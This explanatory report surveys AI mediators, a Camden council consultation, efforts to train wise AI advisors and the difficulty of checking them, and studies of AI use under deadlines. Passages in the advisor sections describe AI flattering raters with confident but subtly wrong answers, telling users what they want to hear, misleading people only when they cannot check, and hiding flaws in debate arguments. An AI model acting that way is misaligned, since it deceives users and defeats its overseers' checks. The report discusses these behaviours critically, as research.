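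### Automated negotiation

Parties to a negotiation often know what they want but need to find terms they can all accept. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) lists three things that make good deals hard to find: too little time, too many parties, and information that nobody wants to reveal. AI could explore many possible agreements and assess how different coalitions would react to each.

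AI could also help when each side has information it wants to keep secret. Suppose one town would pay up to £6 million for a share in its neighbour's recycling plant, and the neighbour would accept anything above £5 million. Neither wants to reveal its limit, so they might haggle for months or give up. If both trusted an AI system, they could give it their figures in confidence, and it could tell them that a deal is possible. Both towns would still have a reason to misstate their limits, and if both exaggerated enough, the system would report that no deal was possible.

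Tessler and colleagues suggest a more limited use, in which an AI mediator helps states or parties agree on the text of a document and leaves the most sensitive details to ordinary diplomacy. All sides would first have to agree to use the mediator.

Forethought warns that coordination tools could help small cliques gain power at everyone else's expense, and that people might commit to choices before they are wise enough to make them well. Saving time could make the second danger worse, because if a deal takes only an afternoon, the public may not have a chance to find out what its representatives are about to sign.

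### When people agree on the words

The main criticism of AI mediators is that a group can agree on a statement and still disagree about the issue. A system designed to find wording everyone will endorse can succeed by making the wording vague. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes several criticisms of the Habermas Machine. Volpe argues that Habermas never thought discussion should be steered towards consensus, so a machine that optimizes for consensus may undermine the free exchange it is supposed to help. Palomo Hernández argues that choosing what to optimize already means taking a view on what deliberation is for.

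Hidden disagreement is common in ordinary conversation. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Alignment*, give the example of a technical lead who tells an engineer to learn Torch, a programming tool, before fixing some code. The engineer agrees and spends a week learning the modern version, PyTorch, but the lead meant the old one. Neither was careless, and nothing in the conversation would have revealed the misunderstanding to a listener.

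To find hidden disagreements, the researchers have a model read the meeting transcript and write multiple-choice questions, which each participant answers alone. If two people choose different answers, they may disagree without knowing it. Across 18 real meetings, this method exposed an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that the participants confirmed they had not voiced.

The questions still miss many disagreements. In tests on artificial conversations with planted disagreements, the best general-purpose model found about 58% of them, and fewer than half of its questions were useful. Stronger models may do better, but Liu and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to private assumptions that never appear in the transcript.

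Defenders of the Habermas Machine answer that common ground doesn't have to mean full agreement. Tessler and colleagues use the term to mean what people accept for the purposes of a discussion. A statement can list where the group agrees and where it disagrees, which gives the next meeting an agenda. People may also endorse a statement because they think the process was fair, which the 2024 paper calls "settled disagreement".

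This is a good answer to the objection that mediation must suppress dissent, but a weaker answer to the objection that it produces vague statements. The system selects the statements it predicts people will like most, and an honest list of disagreements may be less popular than a pleasant generality. The experiments provide some evidence against this concern, since outside judges found the machine's statements more informative than the human ones, and people's positions converged as well as their wording. But the measure of position was coarse. Two people who both wanted a higher minimum wage counted as agreeing, even if one wanted an extra 20 pence an hour and the other wanted an extra £5.

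A group could test its agreement using the method from *Illusion of Alignment*. Before the group adopts a statement, each member would privately answer a few questions about what it commits them to, such as who pays, how much and by when. This would add several minutes to a 15-minute round, but would be much less disruptive than discovering the dispute after the work had begun.

### A trial in Camden

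Public bodies have begun to use such tools, though mostly to consult people rather than to make binding decisions. One of the best-documented cases is Who Cares?, a consultation on adult social care that the London borough of Camden ran from September 2025 to March 2026. It was the first trial of Waves, a €1 million project to make local democracy "easier, quicker and cheaper", in the words of New Local (2025), one of the partners.

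Camden Council's *We Care* (2026), the report to the council's Cabinet, describes how more than 1,200 residents first said what would matter most to them if they needed care. A representative panel of 41 then ranked the main themes and suggested actions. After about 550 more residents had commented, 30 of the panel returned to agree on what people should expect from the council, central government, care workers, communities and one another. The report credits the high turnout to local organizations and active outreach, and warns that technology alone doesn't guarantee it.

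Some of the panel's discussions had a trained facilitator. In others, software prompted anyone who had been silent. Demos, the think tank that led the trial, reports in *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* that between 83% and 93% of participants felt able to share their views in the sessions without a facilitator. But some groups sat in silence at first, quieter people sometimes said almost nothing, and several participants found even 10 to 15 minutes too long. Demos is undecided about doing without human facilitators. These results are less encouraging than Stanford's, possibly because the software did less to structure the conversation.

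The panel decided that 73% support would count as consensus, and each of the five sets of expectations received between 83% and 97%. If all 30 members voted, at least 25 supported each set. The headings include "Fair & Sustainable Funding" and "Act Respectfully & With Kindness". People can easily support fair funding without agreeing on what is fair. Earlier in the process, residents had asked whether anyone should have to sell their house to pay for care. The panel discussed trade-offs over funding, but a vote on a list of expectations can't show how far its members agreed about who should pay.

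The report proposed that the Cabinet note the expectations, use them to influence the national debate and recommend a themed debate in the full council. It didn't propose making any of them policy immediately, although they will inform the borough's next strategy. The trial therefore can't show whether people would take part in good faith if the outcome were binding, a question the 2026 assessment of the Habermas Machine also leaves open.

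Camden's consultation began on 22 September, and the report was due before the Cabinet on 6 July, 287 days later. The gaps between the first three phases came to 72 days, a quarter of the total, and faster analysis might have saved some of that time. Another 117 days passed between the end of the consultation and the Cabinet meeting. Camden says it still prefers in-person or hybrid participation to a fully digital process.

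## AI advisors trained to be wise, and the difficulty of checking them

An AI mediator can find a proposal that a group will accept, but it doesn't judge whether the proposal is good. A wise advisor is an AI trained to give sound advice on hard, unclear decisions while people keep the power to act. The committee that reformed kidney allocation spent about three years on its first formula, which a good advisor might have warned against. But advice saves time only if people can rely on it without redoing the thinking themselves, and it is usually hardest to tell whether advice is good for the decisions that most need wisdom.

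### What wisdom means here

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) treats wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analysis can't solve. The nurse's choice about the job in another city is one such problem. She has no common scale for comparing her salary with her closeness to her mother. A few years in the new city might change what she wants, so she might judge the move differently then than she does now. She also can't list everything that might happen, let alone give each outcome a meaningful probability. Other problems can't be solved by analysis because they are chaotic, the facts keep changing, they lie far outside anyone's experience, or the calculation would take too long.

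People often deal with such problems by using rules of thumb, such as "put family first", or by telling themselves a story about how things might go wrong. These methods can conflict. In one of the paper's examples, Daphne, an eminent cardiologist with a puzzling patient, could follow either "trust your judgment" or "trust knowledgeable experts".

Choosing between them takes metacognition, which means monitoring and steering one's own thinking. Daphne recognizes that she doesn't understand the symptoms and consults a much more junior colleague who knows the patient's history. She considers whether anything about this patient makes the colleague's knowledge less relevant, and then accepts the colleague's view. Johnson and colleagues argue that metacognition is the part of wisdom at which AI systems are weakest.

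### Four ways to train an advisor

Leong, in *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, compares four methods, and describes the assessments as "essentially hot-takes".

The direct approach is to train a wise advisor the way chatbots are usually trained. People write examples of wise answers and rate the model's own attempts, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This method is powerful and easy to set up, but wisdom is very hard to rate. People disagree about what wisdom is, and it may take years and many different situations to show whether advice was wise. The wording of a question often reveals what the user hopes to hear, so the model can learn to agree with them. Vague answers are also a problem, because a rater may interpret an answer sensibly and approve it, while a later user may interpret it differently and act foolishly.

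In the principled approach, researchers would work out the principles of wisdom and build an AI that follows them. An AI built on a complete theory would give consistent advice, but Leong doubts that researchers could finish such a theory in fifty years and expects a partial one to have large blind spots. People would probably also have to rate how well the AI followed the principles, which brings back the main weakness of the direct approach.

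The scattergun approach uses a fixed collection of sayings and anecdotes. A model learns from users' ratings which ones to show in a given situation. Because the model can't write its own text, it has fewer ways to manipulate anyone, but it also gives little help with applying the advice. The nurse might receive both "fortune favours the bold" and "look before you leap" on the same evening and have to work out which one applies.

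The last method is imitation. Developers would choose people they consider wise and train a separate model to predict what each of them would say. In Leong's rough plan, each model trains first on ordinary internet text, then on serious material, such as philosophy essays and conversations in which people earnestly try to answer a question. It then trains on the work of everyone in the chosen group, and finally on the work of the person it is meant to imitate. Users could consult several of these models or have them discuss a problem.

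### The case for imitating wise people

Leong considers imitation the most promising of the four, largely because developers can check it. It may take decades to become clear whether a piece of advice is wise, but developers can ask a living person whether they would have said it. For a dead author, they can hold back some of the writings during training and see whether the model predicts them. Errors should also be less dangerous, because misleading people about what a particular philosopher would say does less harm than misleading them about what is true.

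Another argument for imitating individuals is that a model of one person keeps that person's principles together, whereas training on the averaged ratings of many people risks mixing principles from different people. Leong suggests that Warren Buffett might give wise advice about getting rich and the Dalai Lama about spiritual growth, but a mixture of the two could be worse than either. Users may also trust imitations less blindly, because they can see the imitations disagree.

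The choice of whom to imitate is plainly subjective. Leong considers this an advantage, because the direct approach depends just as much on the choice of raters but makes that dependence less noticeable.

The wisest people may refuse to take part, the dead can't answer new questions, and later stages of training may undo earlier ones. The more basic limitation is that even a perfect imitation gives only the answer the person would give, and that answer may be wrong. Someone who has given excellent career advice for forty years may have no special insight into the legal standing of digital minds. The developers can ask this person whether the imitation is accurate, but the person's agreement would be weak evidence that the advice is good.

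### Training machines to monitor their own thinking

Johnson and colleagues think an AI could learn rules of thumb from experience and from other people, much as humans do, but that metacognition needs a different kind of training. They suggest training a model first to recognize when a situation calls for intellectual humility, for example, and then to show it. A humble answer to the nurse might begin by asking what she had left out. Alternatively, developers could train the model's explanation of its strategy and its final answer together.

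They also list design changes to the systems. A model could stop at set points to check its confidence, and look for outside confirmation if its confidence was too low. It could give less weight to sources that had often misled it. A separate auditor model could look for contradictions, or several independent systems could be required to agree before giving an answer on a critical task.

The proposed test of these advisors would start from psychologists' measures of wise reasoning in people. An AI would receive a detailed dilemma and reflect on what to do next, and human raters would score its reflections against criteria set in advance. Some dilemmas would concern the AI's own conduct, such as whether to carry out an ethically doubtful request.

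This approach assesses the reasoning as well as the outcome, but it still relies on human raters. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that an answer "may please a human judge for the wrong reasons". A model could learn to mention several perspectives and admit some uncertainty in every answer without weighing anything.

Confidence is easier to test, at least on questions with known answers. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) describes confidence as an explicit evaluation that a choice is correct, so developers can compare it with how often the choice is correct. If a well-calibrated model is 80% sure of each of a thousand answers, about 800 should be right. But a model that is well calibrated on trivia or medical diagnosis may not be on whether to move house. The same paper suggests that better metacognition could help models become more self-directed and learn more efficiently,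 so it might make AI more powerful as well as more prudent.

### Rivals with advisors they both trust

In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber imagines how such advisors could help a whole society facing a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems and progress runs out of control. Goldhaber argues that if people trusted their advisors, and the advisors deserved that trust, the advisors would warn them if the danger was real. The advisors would also need shared epistemics, a common basis for reasoning that lets people trust one another's advisors as well as their own.

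In one scenario, almost everyone in the world has such an advisor. People learn that they stand to lose from an uncontrolled explosion and that nearly everyone else has received similar advice. A large majority then discovers that it agrees, which puts more pressure on governments than a poll or petition would. In the other, rival governments use advisors to understand the strategic situation, including how an attack on another country's AI systems might escalate. The advisors also recommend hardware and institutions that would let each side check that the others were keeping an agreement.

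This could settle a dispute about facts quickly, but it would not remove a real conflict of interest. Suppose two governments each value a joint halt at 4 and racing ahead while the other halts at 3. If each knows the other has the same analysis and will halt, both do best to halt. But if racing ahead alone is worth 5, excellent advice will only make the temptation clearer, and the governments will need inspections and penalties.

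Goldhaber does not propose building advisors that argue for a halt, and thinks that fixing the answer in advance would destroy people's trust. But the argument assumes that the advice will be good, and Goldhaber lists the difficulty of checking it among the reasons for scepticism. The companies that build the advisors might also profit from advice that plays down the risks of AI.

### Fields where answers are quick to check

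A developer can have a model attempt a programming task, run its code through a set of tests, reward the attempts that pass, and repeat the process a great many times. This is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2025), says that models trained this way learn to break a problem into intermediate steps and to go back and forth until they work it out.

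The tests provide ground truth, an independent way to tell whether an answer is right. Mathematics has it too, because a program can check a formal proof line by line. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research*, an Inspecting Intelligence essay about how training affects open-ended thinking, notes that models are making new discoveries in mathematics even though their prose has become more formulaic and full of jargon.

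Ground truth takes much longer to obtain in other fields. The podcaster Dwarkesh points out in *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* that verifying a scientific theory can take decades or centuries, and that the better theory sometimes makes worse predictions at first. Copernicus published his case for the Earth's motion around the Sun in 1543, but astronomers didn't measure the resulting shift in a star's apparent position until 1838. A training process that rewarded only immediate accuracy might well have rejected his theory.

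People get even less feedback on strategy and personal decisions, since they never see the results of the options they rejected, and they may get none on philosophical questions.

Dai expects AI to speed up mathematics, coding, technology and the manipulation of people much more than philosophy or long-range strategy, because AI training needs either huge amounts of data or quick, cheap feedback. He has warned for several years that this imbalance could be dangerous, since new technology would raise hard questions faster than people could answer them, even with AI's help. He thinks AI could even slow philosophy down if it became better at making bad ideas convincing than at finding good ones.

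The gap may narrow for two reasons. Researchers are working on several ways to improve models' metacognition, which could help them in every field. And if training on checkable tasks stops producing gains elsewhere, developers will have more reason to look for methods that work with little feedback. But such methods would probably make AI more capable in general, so they might not give people more time.

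Dai himself has suggested a reason for hope, which is that philosophy and strategic thinking mostly don't have to wait for experiments, as science often does. If AI became good at them, it could speed them up far more than it could speed up science. In the terms used earlier, their compressible share is large, but only if people can trust the AI's conclusions.

### When training rewards approval

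Without ground truth, developers usually ask people which answers they prefer. Suppose raters approve 70% of answers that are sound but admit some doubt, and 85% of answers that are confident, well written and subtly wrong. If the model can produce both kinds equally easily, training will favour the wrong ones. This can happen even when raters are careful and honest, if they find confidence a little more appealing than soundness.

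This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize for it. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* asks how anyone could tell whether a new way of framing a question is "actually clarifying, rather than just satisfying". People are bad at telling the two apart in the moment, probably because they easily overestimate how well they understand things, as in Fernbach's experiment.

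Forethought calls the resulting danger "epistemic misalignment", in which powerful tools steer people's thinking away from the truth without their noticing. Even a tool without hostile aims, if it merely learned to satisfy its users, could lead them to hand over the future to digital minds that aren't conscious, or to mistreat digital minds that are. A tool with hostile aims could exploit the same weakness by misleading people only when they couldn't check its answers.

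Forethought expects many tools to become useful before the difficulty of checking their advice matters much, because general-purpose models already make reasonable judgments. The problem grows as developers try to turn a decent advisor into an excellent one. By then, the advisor may have better judgment than the people rating it, and they will have trouble telling improvements from more persuasive mistakes.

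Replacing the human raters with an AI judge makes training much cheaper, but the judge has the same difficulty. Inspecting Intelligence argues that the judge would pull the model towards whatever it already believed. Forethought describes a regress, in which each AI depends on the judgment of an earlier one. Suppose 2% of the first system's judgments are subtly wrong. If that share falls by 30% with each generation, it will be below 0.1% after ten, but if it grows by 30%, it will reach about 28%. Without ground truth, developers may not be able to tell which is happening.

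### Whether success in mathematics makes AI worse at philosophy

Inspecting Intelligence raises the possibility that RLVR harms open-ended thinking, for example by rewarding guesses. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, a model scores higher on average by guessing, even with only a 10% chance of being right. The essay cites a test of factual questions about people in which OpenAI's o3 model made up answers 33% of the time, about twice as often as its predecessor, o1.

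Developers can discourage guessing by subtracting a point for each wrong answer, so that guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more likely right than wrong. But this works only for questions whose answers the developers know. The right response to a philosophical question may be that nobody knows, or that the question is confused, and a scoring system built around final answers has no obvious way to reward such a response.

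RLVR may also narrow the range of ideas a model produces. In some experiments, trained models solved more problems than untrained ones when each had a single attempt per problem, but fewer when each had many. Other researchers dispute this, reporting that longer and more careful training expands what models can solve. Models also lose variety at earlier stages of training, partly because they stop producing bad answers.

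The same training helps a model hold a long argument together and check its steps, which philosophers also need to do. Inspecting Intelligence therefore proposes that AI companies keep copies of a model from before and after each major kind of training, and that trained philosophers grade each copy's reasoning. If an earlier copy did better, the companies could develop it separately for philosophical work. Inspecting Intelligence found no comparison of this kind, so for now the harm is a plausible guess.

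### Testing AI on philosophical arguments

It is often easier to judge an argument than a conclusion. People who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true can still agree that a particular objection misses the point. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* to test AI on questions with no accepted answer and no agreed method for finding one. They collected 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and politics. Experts rated each critique for centrality, strength, accuracy and clarity, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 1.

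One of the texts claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. A plausible-sounding critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim enters with the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The experts gave the critique between 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave it 0.9 and praised its insight.

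This was one of the model's largest mistakes, but Cooper and colleagues consider it fairly typical of how models failed, in that the model reached the wrong conclusion without thinking very much. They also measured how often each model ranked two critiques of the same text in a different order from the main expert, counting a mistake more heavily when the expert saw a bigger difference between the two. The best model, GPT-5, had an average error of 0.080, less than half the 0.173 for random ratings. Newer models generally did better than older ones.

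Extended reasoning before answering has helped models a lot in mathematics, but it made little difference in philosophy. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models, with one model in each pair using extended reasoning and the other not. The reasoning model did better in six pairs, worse in three and the same in one, and all the differences were smaller than the margins of error. Their best guess is that models learn to reason this way mainly on mathematics and code, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophy.

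All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do much better. The test could also inflate any model's score. Critiques written by AI were disproportionately weak, and long ones written by the researchers were almost always strong, so a model could score well by recognizing the style. The experts' ratings are partly subjective, although they can be close. Four experts gave one critique of approval voting overall scores between 0.27 and 0.35.

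Other tests suggest that language models are particularly weak at judging arguments. *ArgBench* (2026), which combines 46 existing tasks, reports that models found it harder to assess an argument's quality than to find arguments in a text, reason about them or write new ones. Assessing quality is the skill an advisor needs most, because it has to tell good reasons from ones that only sound good.

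Forethought argued in 2024 that a good benchmark can inspire people to work on beating it for a long time. If so, a benchmark that gives high scores to answers that only sound wise could misdirect people's work for years.

### Dai's worry about philosophy itself

Dai's deepest concern is that people don't know what makes philosophical reasoning good, which is the question metaphilosophy studies. Mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof, but philosophers who have read the same arguments often reach opposite conclusions, and they have no further test to show who is right.

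He pictures a philosophical problem as a tree of arguments, replies to them, replies to the replies and so on. If every argument gets three replies, ten rounds produce about 88,000 arguments. Cooper and colleagues' experts took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique. At ten minutes per argument, one person would need more than seven years of full-time work to assess them all. AI could write the tree in far less time, but nobody knows in advance how much of it they need to see, and people would have to rely on AI to choose which branches to read, or be tempted to let it draw the conclusion as well.

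How an advisor should be trained can also depend on whether an unsettled philosophical theory is true. Dai gives the example of moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. An AI that only helped people pursue their existing values might help them do wrong if moral realism is correct, while an AI built to find and obey objective moral truths could be disastrous if it is false. Another theory, noncognitivism, implies, according to Dai, that people can't be wrong about their values. A developer who never considers how an AI should help people examine their values has in effect assumed that noncognitivism is true.

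Dai is alarmed that AI companies' alignment teams, which work on making AI behave as intended, have almost no professional philosophers to advise them. He compares this to building a particle collider with engineers but no physicists. Hiring philosophers would help but wouldn't solve the problem, because philosophers have no settled theory of ethics or of philosophical method.

Lukas Gloor's view, described earlier, makes the problem smaller for some personal decisions. If people partly create their values by committing to them, an advisor that gets the facts right and doesn't push the nurse may have no hidden truth left to miss. But this view is itself a disputed philosophical theory, and it doesn't help with questions such as whether a digital mind can suffer.

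### Ways to check an advisor

Forethought suggests that people who want wise advisors should start collecting examples of good judgment now. They could assemble a large set of decisions that careful people consider wise, or record researchers' internal discussions so that AI can learn how the work is done. Starting early is valuable because this takes human time, which AI can't speed up much. Human judgment will also account for a growing share of the cost as AI does more of the other development work. An advisor trained this way would also learn its teachers' mistakes, especially any that most of them shared.

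Self-play would reduce the need for human examples. A program can become superhuman at chess by playing against itself, because the rules decide who has won. In a debate, a judge has to pick the winner, and two AIs competing for the judge's approval may merely learn to persuade.

*ArgGYM* (2026) removes the judge by generating artificial problems whose answers a program can verify. The problems involve defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion that seemed justified. The researchers used the program's verdicts as rewards to train a model, which could teach an advisor to notice when one argument defeats another. However, each problem specifies which arguments take priority, while the nurse has to decide for herself whether her mother matters more than her career.

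People could also consult several advisors. If three advisors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If all three make the same errors, as systems built on similar models may, the majority will still be right only 80% of the time. This is also a difficulty in Goldhaber's scenario, where rival governments need advisors that reason alike to trust each other's advisors, but greater similarity makes the advisors' agreement weaker evidence that they are right.

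Having the advisors debate may expose some mistakes. But an advisor could hide a flaw in an argument so long and complicated that neither its opponent nor the audience could find it. Cooper and colleagues consider this problem at least as relevant in philosophy as elsewhere.

A track record is better evidence where outcomes are observable. Forethought suggests training models only on text from before a certain date, then testing them on questions whose answers came later. A model trained only on text up to 2015 could make thousands of forecasts about the following decade, and researchers could score them in a day to see which forecasting methods work. These scores can't show whether an advisor is right about what people should value, and people might trust an advisor too much on such questions because its forecasting record is excellent.

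Audits can help assess qualities that an advisor's track record doesn't show. Outsiders who can inspect how an advisor works and measure how it behaves can find out whether it gives different advice to people with different politics, or plays down risks that would embarrass its developer. Forethought thinks organizations that can't afford to build advisors could still audit them. Auditors can detect inconsistency and bias without knowing the right answer, but an advisor that is consistently wrong could still pass such an audit.

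Johnson and colleagues conclude that no advance test can replace real-world experience, so society should adopt these systems slowly. A city council could start with reversible decisions whose results appear within a year, such as a trial change to bus routes, and record which advice it followed and which it rejected. The council would learn a good deal about how well the advisor judges bus routes, but less about whether to trust it with a decision that can be made only once.

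## What AI does to thinking under a deadline

A city council that has to vote this afternoon can't introduce an AI advisor gradually. Its members must choose whether to read the briefing papers first or ask an AI about them first. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) tested versions of this choice on 393 people in the United States. Starting with AI appeared to help people who had ten minutes and hinder those who had thirty.

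### Ten minutes or thirty

Each participant played a council member in a town whose water a company had contaminated. The company offered to deal with the pollution if the town dropped its lawsuits and gave up future claims. Participants wrote an essay explaining whether they would accept, using seven documents that varied in relevance, trustworthiness and the side they favoured. The documents included a government brochure on the chemical's toxicity, a campaign group's pamphlet, and an irrelevant birthday interview with the company's founder.

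The researchers randomly assigned each person a time limit and access to a chatbot for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it, or none of it. In a pilot, people without a limit took about 20 minutes. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. It had the seven documents but couldn't search the web.

Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each assessment of a source's trustworthiness. They lost a point for each fabrication, writing error or repeated argument. Participants then summarized the documents from memory, for up to seven points.

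| When AI was available | Essay, 10 minutes | Essay, 30 minutes | Recall, 10 minutes | Recall, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

The effect of the chatbot's timing clearly depended on how long people had, but the differences between individual groups are less certain. With ten minutes, people who had AI from the start did significantly better than those who got it late, but not significantly better than those who never had it. With thirty minutes, no two groups' essay scores differed significantly, so the harm to essays is only a trend.

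The evidence is stronger on what people gained from extra time. Twenty more minutes added about three points for people without AI and nearly four for those who got it late. The extra time added only 1.2 points for people who had AI throughout and 0.7 for those who had it early.

The scores also give a rough idea of how much time AI could replace. Early access raised the ten-minute score by about one point, a third of what people without AI gained from twenty more minutes. A council that used this chatbot to decide in ten minutes instead of thirty would probably reason less well.

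When given thirty minutes, people who had AI throughout remembered about two of the seven documents, compared with three for those without it. They were also worse at judging which sources to trust, getting 34% right compared with 44%. But the groups rated their own critical thinking similarly. Council members who had started with AI might therefore not notice that they had thought less about the evidence.

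### Why the order mattered

One group had AI for the first ten of their thirty minutes, and another had it for the last ten. Both groups worked alone for twenty minutes, but the essays from the group that had AI first scored more than a point lower on average. This suggests that when people use AI may matter as much as how long they use it.

Zhi and colleagues think the chatbot's first answers anchored people, shaping which documents and arguments they considered afterwards. People who had thirty minutes and no AI made 2.1 more arguments than people who had ten minutes. People who started with AI made at most 0.3 more that the chatbot hadn't already given them. People who had AI throughout also went back to the evidence less, opening an average of 2.4 documents while writing, compared with 3.6 for people without AI.

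Most of these people had used the chatbot to summarize or clarify the documents, not to decide for them. This is the kind of help a deep briefing is meant to provide. Anchoring could explain their behaviour, but they may also have felt they had done enough. The records don't show which explanation is right.

People who worked alone for thirty minutes were instead prone to one-sided arguments. Their numbers of arguments for and against the offer differed by 4.4 on average, compared with 3.4 for people who got AI late and made about as many arguments in total. Eight people in the late group had written only arguments against the offer, then added about two in its favour after consulting the chatbot. However, people most often used late access for reassurance, which could be harmful if a chatbot agrees too readily.

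When a decision is urgent, these results favour immediately asking AI for an overview that includes the best arguments on each side and their sources. When there is time to read the evidence, it seems better to form a provisional view before asking the AI what is missing. The hospital manager deciding whether to close a maternity ward could write down the main considerations before opening the briefing.

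How urgent a decision is depends on how much there is to read. Thirty minutes was plenty for seven short documents but would be very little for seven hundred pages. The experiment tested only two time limits, so it can't show at what point people should switch from one approach to the other. Zhi and colleagues suggest that tools could ask users how much time they have and adjust their help.

### Taking advice in a hurry

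A recommendation is quicker to use than a summary, but a rushed person has less chance to notice when it is wrong. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) describes one experiment in which 485 people attempted short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some had 30 seconds per puzzle and others had no time limit. They could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the wrong answer to others.

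People used the chatbot on about half the puzzles, with or without a time limit. On a puzzle without the chatbot, 33% of rushed people and 47% of unhurried people answered correctly. Rushed people who used the chatbot at least twice got 71% right when it was accurate and 12% when it was wrong. For unhurried users, the figures were 80% and 20%.

On these figures, a chatbot would help a rushed person if it was right more than about 35% of the time, but it would need to be right about 44% of the time to help an unhurried person. This comparison is rough, because people who chose to use the chatbot may differ from those who didn't. But it shows how a deadline can make mediocre advice worth having, because people think less well on their own when rushed.

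AI can mislead experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. The AI improved their performance overall, but about 7% of the time it led them to replace a correct estimate with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger.

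Other research on time pressure is mixed, and Rosbach and colleagues cite studies in which people relied on automation less when rushed. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own judgment. More time doesn't necessarily help people tell good advice from bad. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer were better at resisting wrong advice but also rejected more correct advice. They chose how long to take, so the extra time may not have been the cause.

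Experience may help people use quick advice without simply accepting it. In Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues' *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), 228 critical-care physicians chose treatments for difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They typically took under two minutes per case, although the researchers set no deadline. The AI's single recommendation was the best treatment only 32% of the time. Physicians who saw it chose the best treatment 56% of the time, often by changing a poor plan into a similar but better one.

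Physicians without AI chose the best treatment 47% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the result suggests that experts can see advice early without getting stuck on it, because they already have their own understanding of the problem to compare it with. The participants in the water experiment had to develop that understanding from scratch.

### Why AI can feel faster than it is

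In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined whether people know when AI will save them time. The study used 24 short tasks, such as naming ten Olympic medallists or summarizing an article. One group of 401 participants predicted how long the tasks would take, and another group of 836 did them, either alone or with GPT-4o.

People expected AI to save an average of 68.5 seconds per task, but actual times with and without AI did not differ significantly. AI made the difficult tasks 26 seconds faster and didn't speed up the easy ones. People predicted accurately how long they would take alone, but underestimated how long they would take with AI by almost a minute. Yu and colleagues call this the speedup illusion.

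The time with AI went to writing the prompt, waiting for the answer, and reading and using it. Waiting took less than three seconds on average, so even an instant model would have saved almost no time. Amdahl's law applies again here, because most of the time went to work the person still had to do.

Overall, people spent about as long prompting as reading the answers, but this varied by task. On a logic problem, they spent nearly two minutes longer on the answers than on their prompts, because GPT-4o tended to give long, difficult explanations. They took almost two minutes longer than people working alone, although other people had expected AI to save more than two minutes. A newer model could write clearer answers, but users would still have to work out what to ask.

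AI did make the work feel easier. Reported effort fell by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, including on tasks where AI saved no time. Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake saved effort for saved time. After handing mental work to an external aid, which psychologists call cognitive offloading, someone may remember the task as shorter than it was. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it directly, and the people making predictions hadn't yet done the tasks.

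Saving effort can still be useful. A tired committee member might read one more report if AI made the previous one easier. But the people in the water experiment who used AI throughout remembered less, so some of the effort AI removes may help people remember the evidence.

How quickly an answer arrives can also affect how people judge it. NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better* describes an experiment in which 240 people received chatbot replies after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People who waited longer tended to find the answers more thoughtful and useful, even though the model was the same. A company could make its chatbot's advice seem more thoughtful by adding a delay.

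### Longer tasks and the time spent checking

Yu and colleagues' tasks all took less than five minutes, so AI could save little time on them. It could save more on longer tasks. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) gave design tasks to 50 product designers and 50 product managers. Among those who finished, people with an AI tool took about 20% less time. The researchers work for Figma, which makes the tool, and comparing only people who finished could distort the result.

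AI can also improve a decision by making people take longer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial of physicians deciding how to care for patients, those with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) reports that their scores rose by 6.5 percentage points. An earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found no significant difference in time, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that GPT-4 didn't measurably improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning either. GPT-4 is now very old, so these trials are weak evidence of what current models can do.

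Measured time savings also depend on whether checking is counted. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) imagines two analysts who each receive an AI draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst looks much faster but leaves the errors for someone else to deal with.

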